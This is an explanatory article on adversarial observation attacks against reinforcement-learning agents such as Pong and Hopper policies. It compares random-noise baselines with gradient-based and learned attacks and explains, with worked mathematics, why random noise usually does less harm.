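# Random perturbation as a baseline attack on reinforcement-learning agents

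## What is a random attack on a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward for doing well. After training, an engineer may want to know how well the agent performs when its input is slightly wrong, either because a sensor is poor or because someone has tampered with the signal. The easiest way to find out is to add random noise to the input and see whether the agent's score falls. Researchers call this a random attack, although the noise is not tailored to the agent, and they use it mainly as a baseline for judging deliberately designed attacks.

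### The agent and its score

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent receives the environment's current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The agent's observation is the information it receives about the state, which may be incomplete or wrong. The policy is the trained rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its observation. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that outputs either a single action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in that episode. An attack is more successful the more it lowers the return.

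Two tasks serve as examples throughout. One is the Atari game Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their agents the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, so one observation is a list of 28,224 numbers. The return runs from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21.

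The other task is Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure that has to hop forward. According to Farama's *Hopper* documentation, an observation holds 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. An action is three torques, one for each joint. At every step the agent earns 1 for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). An agent that maintains 2.6 metres per second for all 1,000 steps earns roughly 3,600. If it falls at step 200, it earns about a fifth of that, so one badly timed action can lose the agent most of its return.

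### Changing what the agent sees

An observation perturbation is a change to what the agent sees that leaves the true state of the environment untouched. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), counts it among the most extensively studied attacks on these agents. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has a compact statement of it. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $\delta_t$ the perturbation, $\pi$ the policy and $P$ the rule by which the environment moves on, then

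$$a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The perturbation changes the policy's input but not the transition function $P$, so the next state depends only on the true current state and the action. *WMAttack* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind "affect returns only indirectly". If the policy picks the same action for the noisy observation as for the clean one, the perturbation does no harm at that step. For example, a false height reading of 0.69 metres does not end a Hopper episode while the real torso is above 0.7 metres. It does harm only if the agent responds with torques that make the figure stumble.

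The last part of the formula is the budget $\epsilon$, the largest change an attacker may make to any one number in the observation at each step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the allowed observations as a set $B(s)$ around the true state $s$. In the paper's experiments, this set contains every $\hat{s}$ that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each number. Without such a limit, the problem becomes trivial, since an attacker could replace the whole observation.

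Attack budgets can be compared directly only when they use the same units. Zhang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.075$ for Hopper after normalizing the observations so that each number has a comparable spread, while the demonstration-guided attack applies its budget to the raw readings. Multiplying 0.075 by a reading's standard deviation converts it to physical units. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper environment* lists the standard deviations of all 11 readings under an expert agent. With these figures, which would differ somewhat for another agent, the attacker may misreport the torso's height by up to 1.2 centimetres and its tilt by up to about a fifth of a degree.

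The table shows one example draw of noise applied to the expert's average observation. Lengths are in metres, angles in radians, and velocities in metres or radians per second.

| Reading | True value | Largest change allowed | Noise drawn | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.349 | ±0.012 | +0.008 | 1.357 |
| Torso angle | −0.112 | ±0.003 | −0.003 | −0.115 |
| Thigh angle | −0.551 | ±0.011 | +0.002 | −0.549 |
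| Leg angle | −0.132 | ±0.013 | −0.006 | −0.138 |
| Foot angle | −0.004 | ±0.044 | +0.044 | 0.040 |
| Forward velocity | 2.607 | ±0.044 | −0.012 | 2.595 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.023 | ±0.116 | −0.091 | −0.068 |
| Torso angular velocity | −0.016 | ±0.061 | +0.033 | 0.017 |
| Thigh angular velocity | −0.068 | ±0.151 | +0.131 | 0.063 |
| Leg angular velocity | −0.052 | ±0.181 | −0.017 | −0.069 |
| Foot angular velocity | 0.043 | ±0.438 | −0.269 | −0.226 |

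Most of these errors are tiny, but the torso now appears to be sinking when it is rising slightly. Whether that matters depends on the policy.

### The random attack, step by step

A random attack draws its perturbations from a fixed distribution, without using the agent's policy, its observations or its rewards. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw one random number for each number in the observation, from a uniform or normal distribution, for example.
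2. Clip each draw to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$.
3. Add the result to the true observation, and clip again if the sum falls outside the range that observations can take (a pixel cannot be darker than 0).
4. Pass the noisy observation to the policy, and let the environment respond to whatever action comes out.
5. Repeat with fresh noise until the episode ends, and record the return.
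6. Run many episodes with noise and many without, and compare the average returns.

Nothing has to be trained, and no gradient is needed.

Some attacks use random numbers but are not random attacks in this sense. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposes a "naive" attack that draws several noise samples at each step. The attacker evaluates each sample with the agent's value function, which estimates the reward still to come, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. This is a crude form of structured attack because it uses the agent's internals to guide the search.

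### Structured attacks

A structured attack uses a rule, a gradient or a learned attacker to choose a perturbation meant to harm the agent.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from image classification, and Huang and colleagues carried it over to policies. The attacker works out how a small change in each input number would alter a loss $J$, then shifts every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

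$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $x$ the observation, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the policy's weighting of the possible actions. $J$ measures the gap between $y$ and a distribution that puts all its weight on the top-ranked action, so raising $J$ makes the policy less likely to choose that action. The method treats the loss as linear near $x$. The resulting perturbation would be the best possible if the function were linear, but for a neural network it is an approximation that is quick to compute.

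Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and clips the total change to stay within the budget. For policies with continuous actions, like Hopper's torques, attackers often maximize the squared change in the action, as *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) describes. On Pong, Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps with a budget of 1/255, which is one level on a screen's usual brightness scale. The attack lowered an ordinary agent's average return from +21 to −21.

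FGSM and PGD, as described here, corrupt one action at a time, which does not always lower the victim's return by much. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can target the return directly. It observes the true state, outputs a perturbed one, and earns reward when the victim loses it. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such methods as attempts to learn an "optimal" adversary, meaning one that lowers the expected return as far as the perturbation budget allows. In a later variant, PA-AD, the attacker learns which wrong action to provoke, and a gradient method then finds the perturbation that provokes it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this leaves the attacker less to learn, because an action usually has fewer dimensions than a state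 (three against 11 in Hopper).

### What the attacker has to know

These methods differ in how much information they require, as well as in strength. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with a gray area between. For reinforcement learning the lower end needs finer steps, since an eavesdropper might catch the observations but not the actions, or the actions but not the rewards. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Inkawhich and colleagues both draw such distinctions. Put together, they give roughly this order:

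| What the attacker can use | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Only the size and range of the observations (no access) | Inject random noise or a fixed pattern |
| The observations | Learn to predict them, and perturb the features that the prediction relies on |
| Observations and actions | Train an imitation of the policy and attack the imitation |
| The training environment | Train a substitute agent on the same task and attack the substitute |
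| The policy's weights (white-box) | Compute the policy's own gradients |

The attacks in the middle rows work because a perturbation that misleads one network often misleads another trained on a related task. Huang and colleagues found that attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target policy, but were still damaging in most games.

A random attack belongs in the top row. Andam and colleagues compare an attacker in that position to someone who spoofs a GPS or laser sensor and can alter a reading without seeing the original. An attacker with so little access can still use a structured attack. Andam and colleagues built one for teams of cooperating agents, the Hadamard attack, which requires no more access than noise does. It sends each agent a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses at right angles to every other agent's pattern, so that the agents' errors do not line up.

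White-box access is a strong assumption, and few real attackers would have it. NIST justifies studying it as a way to test a system against the worst case, and developers who test their own agents already have the weights. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still assume a white-box attacker who adds bounded perturbations to observations, much as Huang and colleagues did nine years earlier.

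### Design, or mere presence?

Interest in noise as a control goes back to that 2017 work. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games, and every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness step and is lost if the image is saved in the standard 8-bit format.

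When a gradient-based attack makes agents fail, the gradient may have found a real weakness, or the agents might have failed under any disturbance because they had trained only on clean game screens. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) compared random noise with FGSM, but two years later Inkawhich and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the damage came from the adversarial design or "simply the presence of noise".

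A random attack with the same budget helps show whether an attack does harm because of the direction of its perturbation or only because of its size. This control can closely match the attack. In *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on teams of agents, the random baseline draws a random vector, keeps only the signs and multiplies them by $\epsilon$. This is the FGSM formula with random signs in place of the gradient's signs. Both perturbations change every number by the full budget, except where the gradient is exactly zero. They differ only in which numbers go up and which go down, so if FGSM does much more harm, its choice of signs must be responsible.

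The test has three main outcomes. If noise alone breaks the agent, a low return under a designed attack is not yet evidence that the design contributed anything. If noise leaves the return unchanged, the agent can handle typical disturbances of that size but may still fail under the worst one. If a designed attack does no better than noise, either the agent is robust or the attack is poor. This third outcome can occur alongside either of the others, because noise and the designed attack may both break the agent or both leave it unaffected.

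## Why does random noise do less harm than a chosen disturbance of the same size?

An attacker searches for a harmful perturbation within its budget, while random noise with the same budget is drawn by chance from the same set of perturbations. Noise therefore cannot do more expected harm than the best possible attacker. The difference in harm depends mainly on how many numbers the observation contains and on whether errors die out or build up over an episode.

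### Noise cannot beat the optimal adversary

Zhang and colleagues model attacks on observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent in state $s$.

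Take a fixed policy $\pi$, and let $\tilde V(s)$ be the return it can expect from state $s$ onward against the optimal adversary. This value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of the states that may follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

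For each observation $\hat s$ the attacker could show, the sums average the immediate reward plus the future return against the same attacker, over the agent's possible actions and the next states. The minimum selects the observation with the lowest average. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the true $\tilde V$, so a computer can find the optimal adversary exactly in a small environment.

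Random noise draws $\hat s$ from a distribution over $B(s)$, which replaces the minimum in the equation with an average. An average is never lower than the smallest value in it, so with one step remaining, the agent's expected return is at least as high under noise as under the optimal adversary. If this holds with $k$ steps remaining, it also holds with $k+1$, because noise then averages over continuations that are each at least as good for the agent as under the adversary. By induction, it holds for the whole episode.

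Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the attacker as an agent whose actions are the observations it shows the victim and whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. This problem has an optimal solution that involves no randomness, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing observations at random. The result also covers noise that depends on earlier noise, as long as every draw stays inside $B(s)$. It does not cover normally distributed noise without clipping, which occasionally exceeds the budget. The result holds on average, so a single noisy episode can still go worse for the victim than a typical episode under the optimal attack.

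A three-state example in the paper shows how much more harm a chosen disturbance can do than random noise. In each state, one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a policy that always chooses correctly is worth 100. The correct choice is action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others, so the agent always chooses wrongly and the policy's value falls to 0. If the agent instead sees one of the three states at random at every step, the policy's value is about 57, calculated from the same equations with the average in place of the minimum.

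A heuristic attack can still do less harm than random noise, because FGSM, PGD and their relatives only approximate the optimal adversary, sometimes badly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, an ordinary agent's average reward was 4,620 without interference, 4,480 under random noise and 4,589 under an attack that follows the gradient of the agent's value function. The gap between noise and attack is small next to the spread between episodes, so it does not prove that noise was stronger. But the attack showed no advantage over noise, even though a better attack with the same budget reduced the agent's reward to 914.

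According to the paper, the weak attack failed because it searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value. The value function estimates what would happen if the agent were really in the state it observes, but the agent is still in the true state, where a low-value observation may lead it to take a sensible action.

### One step: the signs have to agree

The ordering does not show how large the gap is, but we can estimate it for a single step and a score that depends linearly on the observation, such as one of Hopper's torques or the Pong agent's preference for moving up over moving down. Let $g_i$ be the change in the score for a unit change in the $i$-th input number. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the score by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$.

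An attacker who wants the largest change gives every $\delta_i$ the full size $\epsilon$ and the sign of $g_i$. Every term then pushes in the same direction, and the total is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 .$$

This is the FGSM perturbation. Now give each $\delta_i$ the same size but a random sign. The terms partly cancel. Their average is zero, and since the variances of independent terms add up, the typical size (the standard deviation) of the total is

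$$\epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2} = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 .$$

The worst-case effect is therefore $\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$ times the typical effect of noise. This ratio reaches its maximum, $\sqrt d$, when all $d$ inputs have equal weights. It is about $0.8\sqrt d$ when the weights are drawn at random and $d$ is large.

| Task | Numbers in the observation ($d$) | Ratio with equal weights ($\sqrt d$) | Ratio with random weights (about $0.8\sqrt d$) |
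|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Ant, a simulated four-legged figure | 111 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Humanoid, a simulated human figure | 376 | 19 | 15 |
| Atari, four stacked frames | 28,224 | 168 | 134 |

In the Atari case, a typical draw of random signs might make 14,196 pixels raise the score and 14,028 lower it. These effects cancel except for the surplus of 168 pixels, whereas an attacker chooses the signs so that all 28,224 pixels move the score in the same direction.

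The ratio shrinks when a few inputs matter much more than the rest. If one of Hopper's 11 readings has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, then $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is 20, $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is about 10.5, and the ratio drops from 3.3 to 1.9. With a weight of 100 on that reading, the ratio is 1.1. Coordinating the changes across readings then adds little, and random noise pushes the one important reading in the harmful direction half the time. A Pong policy that relied equally on 400 pixels around the ball and the paddles, and ignored the rest, would have a ratio of 20 instead of 168. The square of the ratio is effectively the number of inputs that matter, and a tester with access to the policy's gradients can compute it at any state.

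Random signs are also the strongest independent noise within the budget. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ is smaller on average, so using it would make every ratio in the table 1.7 times as large.

### From a larger change to a larger loss

How a change in the score affects return depends on how the agent turns scores into actions, so making the change 19 times smaller does not necessarily reduce the loss of return by the same factor.

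If the agent picks from a short list of actions, as in Pong, a perturbation changes its choice only by overturning the lead of the top-ranked action. Suppose the inputs have equal weights and the budget is twice what an optimal attacker would need to do this. Noise then succeeds only when enough of its signs match the attacker's to produce at least half of the maximum effect. With 11 inputs, 67 of the 2,048 possible sign patterns do this, or 3.3%. With 376 inputs, it happens less than once in $10^{20}$ draws, so noise would do practically no damage to such an agent, even though it typically shifts the lead by about a nineteenth as much as the attacker does.

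Continuous actions behave differently because a well-trained agent's torque is close to the best one available. Near the best torque, a small error in either direction does little harm, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The ratio of the losses is therefore the square of the ratio of the errors, $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. For one of Hopper's torques with equal weights, noise would do about an eleventh of the attacker's damage at the same budget, a damage share of 9%. To do equal damage, noise would need 3.3 times the attacker's budget. A modest budget ratio can therefore go with a very small damage share. This calculation applies only to errors too small to make the figure stumble.

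### Do neural networks behave like linear scores?

The $\sqrt d$ argument is of little use unless it also holds for neural networks, which are not linear. Most of the theory concerns image classifiers, which assign each image a label. A policy that chooses from a list of actions does the same with observations, and the action is the label. An attack works by pushing the observation across the decision boundary between observations that lead to one action and those that lead to another.

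Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured perturbations by their Euclidean length rather than by the largest change to any one input. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including the shortest path to the boundary, so nearly all of the noise runs alongside the boundary instead of toward it. The typical angle is about 73 degrees with 11 inputs, 87 degrees with 376 and 89.7 degrees with 28,224.

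Their theorem also covers perturbations that are only partly random. Draw $m$ random directions and let an attacker combine them in whatever proportions do most harm. The length required, $r_m$, is then

$$\lVert r_m \rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\lVert r^* \rVert_2 .$$

The factor falls from $\sqrt d$ when $m = 1$, where the attacker can only scale a single random pattern up or down, to 1 when $m = d$, where the attacker has full control. A small amount of design is enough to make a mostly random disturbance dangerous, because the factor falls quickly at first. If the attacker can combine 1% as many random patterns as there are inputs, the disturbance needs to be ten times the worst-case length, however many inputs there are. For stacked Atari frames, 282 patterns would bring the factor down from 168 to 10.

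The approximation is tight when $m$ is in the hundreds but loose for a single random direction ($m = 1$), because that direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. With Fawzi and colleagues' illustrative settings, the guaranteed range for $m = 1$ runs from about $0.3\sqrt d$ to $33\sqrt d$.

For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires the boundary to be nearly flat close to the observation. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. A larger ball means a flatter boundary. Its radius must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the observation to the boundary, which is more than 141,000 times that distance for one random direction and stacked Atari frames. They do not verify this demanding condition directly, because curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, but they give two kinds of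 indirect evidence. In flat slices, the boundaries of trained networks looked almost straight, except where the regions of several labels meet. For four pairings of network and dataset, the average perturbation length was also within 10% of the prediction for every $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$.

The budget for attacks on agents usually limits the change to each input number separately. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to this case. It compared the budget at which a given small share of noise draws changes the label with the smallest budget at which a worst-case perturbation changes it. Up to constants, the ratio of the first budget to the second is $\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$, the same expression as for the linear score, with $g$ now the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary. When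 only one input matters, the ratio no longer grows with $d$.

Franceschi and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-19, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. A formula with a single fitted constant gave a good estimate of the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. According to the formula, that level is about 160 times the worst-case budget. Because rounding errors act much like uniform noise, the formula also correctly predicted that most images would keep the same label when stored with as few as eight brightness levels per colour.

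More recent experiments support the direction of these results but suggest some caution about the numbers. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a limit on how often noise crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is at a distance $r$ and the noise falls uniformly within a ball of radius $R$ around the observation, then

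$$P(\text{crossing}) \le \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With noise reaching twice as far as the boundary, this is at most 10% for 11 inputs and at most about $10^{-24}$ for 376.

Sutton and colleagues then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of a set of small images that a gradient attack could push across the boundary, taken from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. With noise up to twice as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label for only 0.17% of the test images. The figure was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On larger photographs from ImageNet, noise ten times as long changed the label of only 1.4% to 2.5% of the images, depending on the network.

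Noise was much weaker than the attack, but for the small images it was far stronger than the formula predicts. With 3,072 inputs and noise ten times as long as the attack, 2,000 draws would succeed on about 0.02% of images if the boundary were flat, but they succeeded on 41%. Curved boundaries may explain part of the difference. The gradient attack also probably missed the nearest crossing point often, which would make the real distance to the boundary shorter than the attack length used to estimate it. A ratio estimated from $\sqrt d$ is therefore only a rough guide to scale, especially for a policy network, which differs from an image classifier in its training and often in its size.

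### Why drawing again helps so little

If one random disturbance does little harm, an attacker might try many and keep the most harmful. The "naive" attack from 2017 does this, using the agent's value function to choose among them. This adds little harm when the agent has many inputs.

With many inputs, the effect of random noise on a linear score follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation $\epsilon\lVert g \rVert_2$. The chance that a draw exceeds $k$ standard deviations falls off about as fast as $e^{-k^2/2}$. Among $N$ draws, one can expect to find such a draw only if $N e^{-k^2/2}$ is around 1 or more. Solving for $k$ gives

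$$k \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

The expected value of the best draw is at most 2.1 standard deviations for ten draws, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. With few draws, it is somewhat below the limit. Going from a thousand draws to a million takes 1,000 times as much work and increases the effect by a factor of about 1.4.

Drawing many random disturbances and keeping the most harmful one may be good enough against Hopper. With equal weights on its 11 readings, the worst case is only 3.3 standard deviations from the average random effect, and a computer can try all 2,048 sign patterns. On stacked Atari frames, the worst case is 168 standard deviations away, and a million draws per step would reach about 3% of it. Only one of the $2^{28{,}224}$ sign patterns is the best, but a single gradient computation finds it if the score is linear. Gradient methods have an advantage in high dimensions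 because they need much less computation than random search to find a harmful disturbance.

### Errors over a whole episode

An attacker has a further advantage against an agent because the agent's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, whereas an image classifier handles each image independently.

Suppose a robot is meant to drive along the middle of a corridor, but at each step a misreading shifts it sideways by $\epsilon$. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go left or right, they partly cancel, and after 1,000 steps the robot is typically $\sqrt{1000}\,\epsilon$, or about $32\epsilon$, from the middle. If an attacker makes every shift go left, the robot ends up $1{,}000\epsilon$ from the middle.

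Most agents observe when they are off course and steer back. Suppose an agent removes 10% of its error at each step, while a disturbance of size $\epsilon$ pushes it in one direction or the other. The error $x$ then follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t \pm \epsilon$. With random noise, the sign varies from step to step and the error settles at a typical size of $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about $2.3\epsilon$. With a constant push, the sign stays the same and the error settles at $\epsilon/(1-0.9)$, or $10\epsilon$.

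| Share of the error kept at each step | Typical error under noise | Error under a constant push | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1\epsilon$ | $1\epsilon$ | 1 |
| 90% | $2.3\epsilon$ | $10\epsilon$ | 4.4 |
| 99% | $7.1\epsilon$ | $100\epsilon$ | 14 |
| 100%, after 1,000 steps | $32\epsilon$ | $1{,}000\epsilon$ | 32 |

An agent that corrects itself quickly limits the harm from both random noise and a chosen disturbance, and reduces the difference in harm between them. The difference is also smaller when the noise drifts slowly instead of changing sign at every step.

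The table assumes that noise and the attacker have the same effect at each single step, which understates the attacker's advantage. The attacker also gains within each step by lining up its changes to the inputs, and in a linear system this gain multiplies the gain across steps. For an agent with Hopper's 11 inputs, equal weights and 90% of the error kept from one step to the next, the combined ratio is 3.3 times 4.4, or about 14. A real Hopper is not linear, and the calculation no longer applies once it starts to fall, but the example shows why a task with few inputs can have a larger gap than $\sqrt d$ suggests.

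The build-up over time also makes it hard to guarantee much about the return from what happens at a single step. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss of value under the optimal adversary is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R| \;\times\; D,$$

where $D$ is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800. The value in such a task can never exceed 100, so the bound says something useful only if no perturbation moves the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. The factor is so large because a changed action affects the next state, and through it every state after that.

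### Choosing the moment and leading into traps

An attacker can also choose when to act. In Pong, the paddle's position matters a lot just before the ball arrives but hardly at all while the ball is moving away. Zhang and colleagues report that Lin and others studied an attacker who may perturb only some of the steps. Suppose 10 of an episode's 1,000 steps are critical and the attacker may perturb 10 steps. A well-informed attacker would perturb all 10 critical steps, while picking steps at random would hit an average of one critical step every ten episodes. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* tested this kind of timing in 2017.

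When the attacker may perturb every step, random noise is present at every critical moment, but it must also happen to have the right signs at those moments to do harm. An attacker that plans can do more harm by setting up a critical moment several steps ahead.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PA-AD, calls an attacker myopic if it works out each perturbation independently, without planning ahead. A myopic attacker keeps the agent from choosing its best action at the current step, whereas the strongest attacker may let it choose well for a while if that leads the agent into a trap.

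One of their proofs uses a small environment with two decisions, illustrated here with example numbers. A robot at a fork can take a road, which is worth 6, or a bridge, which is worth 10 if the robot crosses correctly and nothing if it steps off. Normally the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.8 and then crosses correctly with probability 0.8. The attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.7.

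| Attacker | Chance of taking the bridge | Chance of crossing correctly | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Short-sighted | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Far-sighted | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the robot behaves normally, the bridge has an expected value of 8 and the road has 6. The short-sighted attacker therefore steers the robot toward the road, which keeps it away from the place where the attacker could hurt it most. The far-sighted attacker encourages the robot to take the bridge and then makes it step off. If the noise is independent and leaves both probabilities unchanged on average, the expected return stays at 7.6.

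Sun and colleagues proved that four common families of step-by-step attack can all miss the optimum in this way. These attacks lower the chance of the best action, raise the chance of the worst one, push the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value, or move its behaviour as far as possible from normal. An attack that misses the optimum can still do serious damage, and the short-sighted attacker in the example destroys more than half of the return. The proofs show that there are environments where these attacks miss the optimum, but not that such environments are common.

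Another theorem in Sun and colleagues' paper helps explain why random noise does so little harm. It concerns the set of behaviours that an attacker can induce in the agent within the budget. Some optimal attack always produces a behaviour on the outer edge of this set, where the attacker has pushed the agent's behaviour as far as it will go in some direction. With many inputs, random noise almost never gets near the edge and instead produces behaviours close to the agent's own.

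### When noise is not weak

The argument has several conditions, and noise can be a serious attack when they fail. The simplest case is an agent with few inputs. In a pole-balancing task with four readings, the gap between noise and a chosen disturbance is only a factor of $\sqrt d = 2$, and less if the pole's angle matters more than the other readings. The gap may also be small for an agent with hundreds of inputs if it has learned to rely on one or two of them.

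In unstable tasks, errors grow unless the agent corrects them. Suppose that a robot has tipped too far for its policy to recover, and that each step now multiplies the error by 1.1 and adds a disturbance of size $\epsilon$. The error reaches $1{,}000\epsilon$ after about 48 steps under a constant push and about 64 under random noise. At any given step, the push produces an error about 4.6 times as large, but the error grows so fast that noise produces the same error about 16 steps later. If the robot falls at that error, the push makes it fall only about 16 steps sooner in an episode of 1,000.

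When a single slip is fatal, noise has many chances to succeed in an episode, but this helps only if each draw has a reasonable chance of causing the slip. With 11 equally weighted inputs, a draw of random signs produces at least half of the maximum effect 3.3% of the time. If a push of that size is enough to topple the figure at any of 100 vulnerable moments in an episode, noise topples it in 96% of episodes. With 376 inputs, the chance per draw is below $10^{-20}$, so even a million vulnerable moments make no practical difference.

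Noise also works when the agent has almost no margin. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical observations lie closer to the boundary as the number of inputs grows, so the chance that noise pushes an observation across it does not shrink. An agent is in this position whenever it rates two actions almost equally. Often this is harmless because the actions may be about equally good, as when the Pong ball is far away. It is dangerous when the ratings are close only because training was poor and one of the actions is a serious mistake.

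Finally, noise looks weaker than a designed attack only over a certain range of budgets. The return in Pong cannot fall below −21, so if the budget is large enough for noise to push the agent that low, a designed attack cannot lower the return further, however much better it chooses the signs of its perturbation.

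## How should the random baseline be built and measured?

Two random-noise attacks with the same budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$ can differ threefold in the size of their disturbances, because the budget is only an upper limit and noise from some distributions comes much closer to that limit than noise from others. The result also depends on what the tester compares the noise with and how many episodes they average over.

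### Five kinds of noise

Andam and colleagues say most earlier studies used only uniform or normal noise. They ran five families of noise against teams of agents and clipped every perturbation to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. In the table, $\delta$ is the change to one number in the observation. Its typical size is the root mean square, the square root of the average of $\delta^2$. The last two columns follow from the formulas, after clipping.

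| Noise | Rule before clipping | Average change | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\delta \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$ | 0 | $0.58\epsilon$ |
| Normal | $\delta \sim N(0, \epsilon^2)$ | 0 | $0.72\epsilon$ |
| Random signs | $\delta = +\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with equal probability | 0 | $1.00\epsilon$ |
| Exponential | $\delta \ge 0$ with density $\lambda e^{-\lambda\delta}$, where $\lambda = -\ln(0.01)/\epsilon$ | $+0.21\epsilon$ | $0.30\epsilon$ |
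| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | each $\delta$ starts from the previous one (formula below) | $+0.91\epsilon$ | $0.92\epsilon$ |

Independent noise that averages zero affects a linear score in proportion to the noise's typical size. Normal noise therefore needs 1.4 times the budget of random signs to have the same effect. Exponential noise is much smaller than the others because its formula keeps 99% of draws within the budget, so most are close to zero.

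Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise drifts instead of starting afresh at every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \theta(\mu - \delta_t) + \sigma z_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, $\mu$ is the level to which the noise returns, $\theta$ is the fraction of the remaining distance to $\mu$ that the noise covers per step, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random term. Andam and colleagues set $\mu = \epsilon$, $\theta \approx \epsilon$ and $\sigma \approx \epsilon/10$. The table gives the values for $\epsilon = 0.1$ once the noise has settled.

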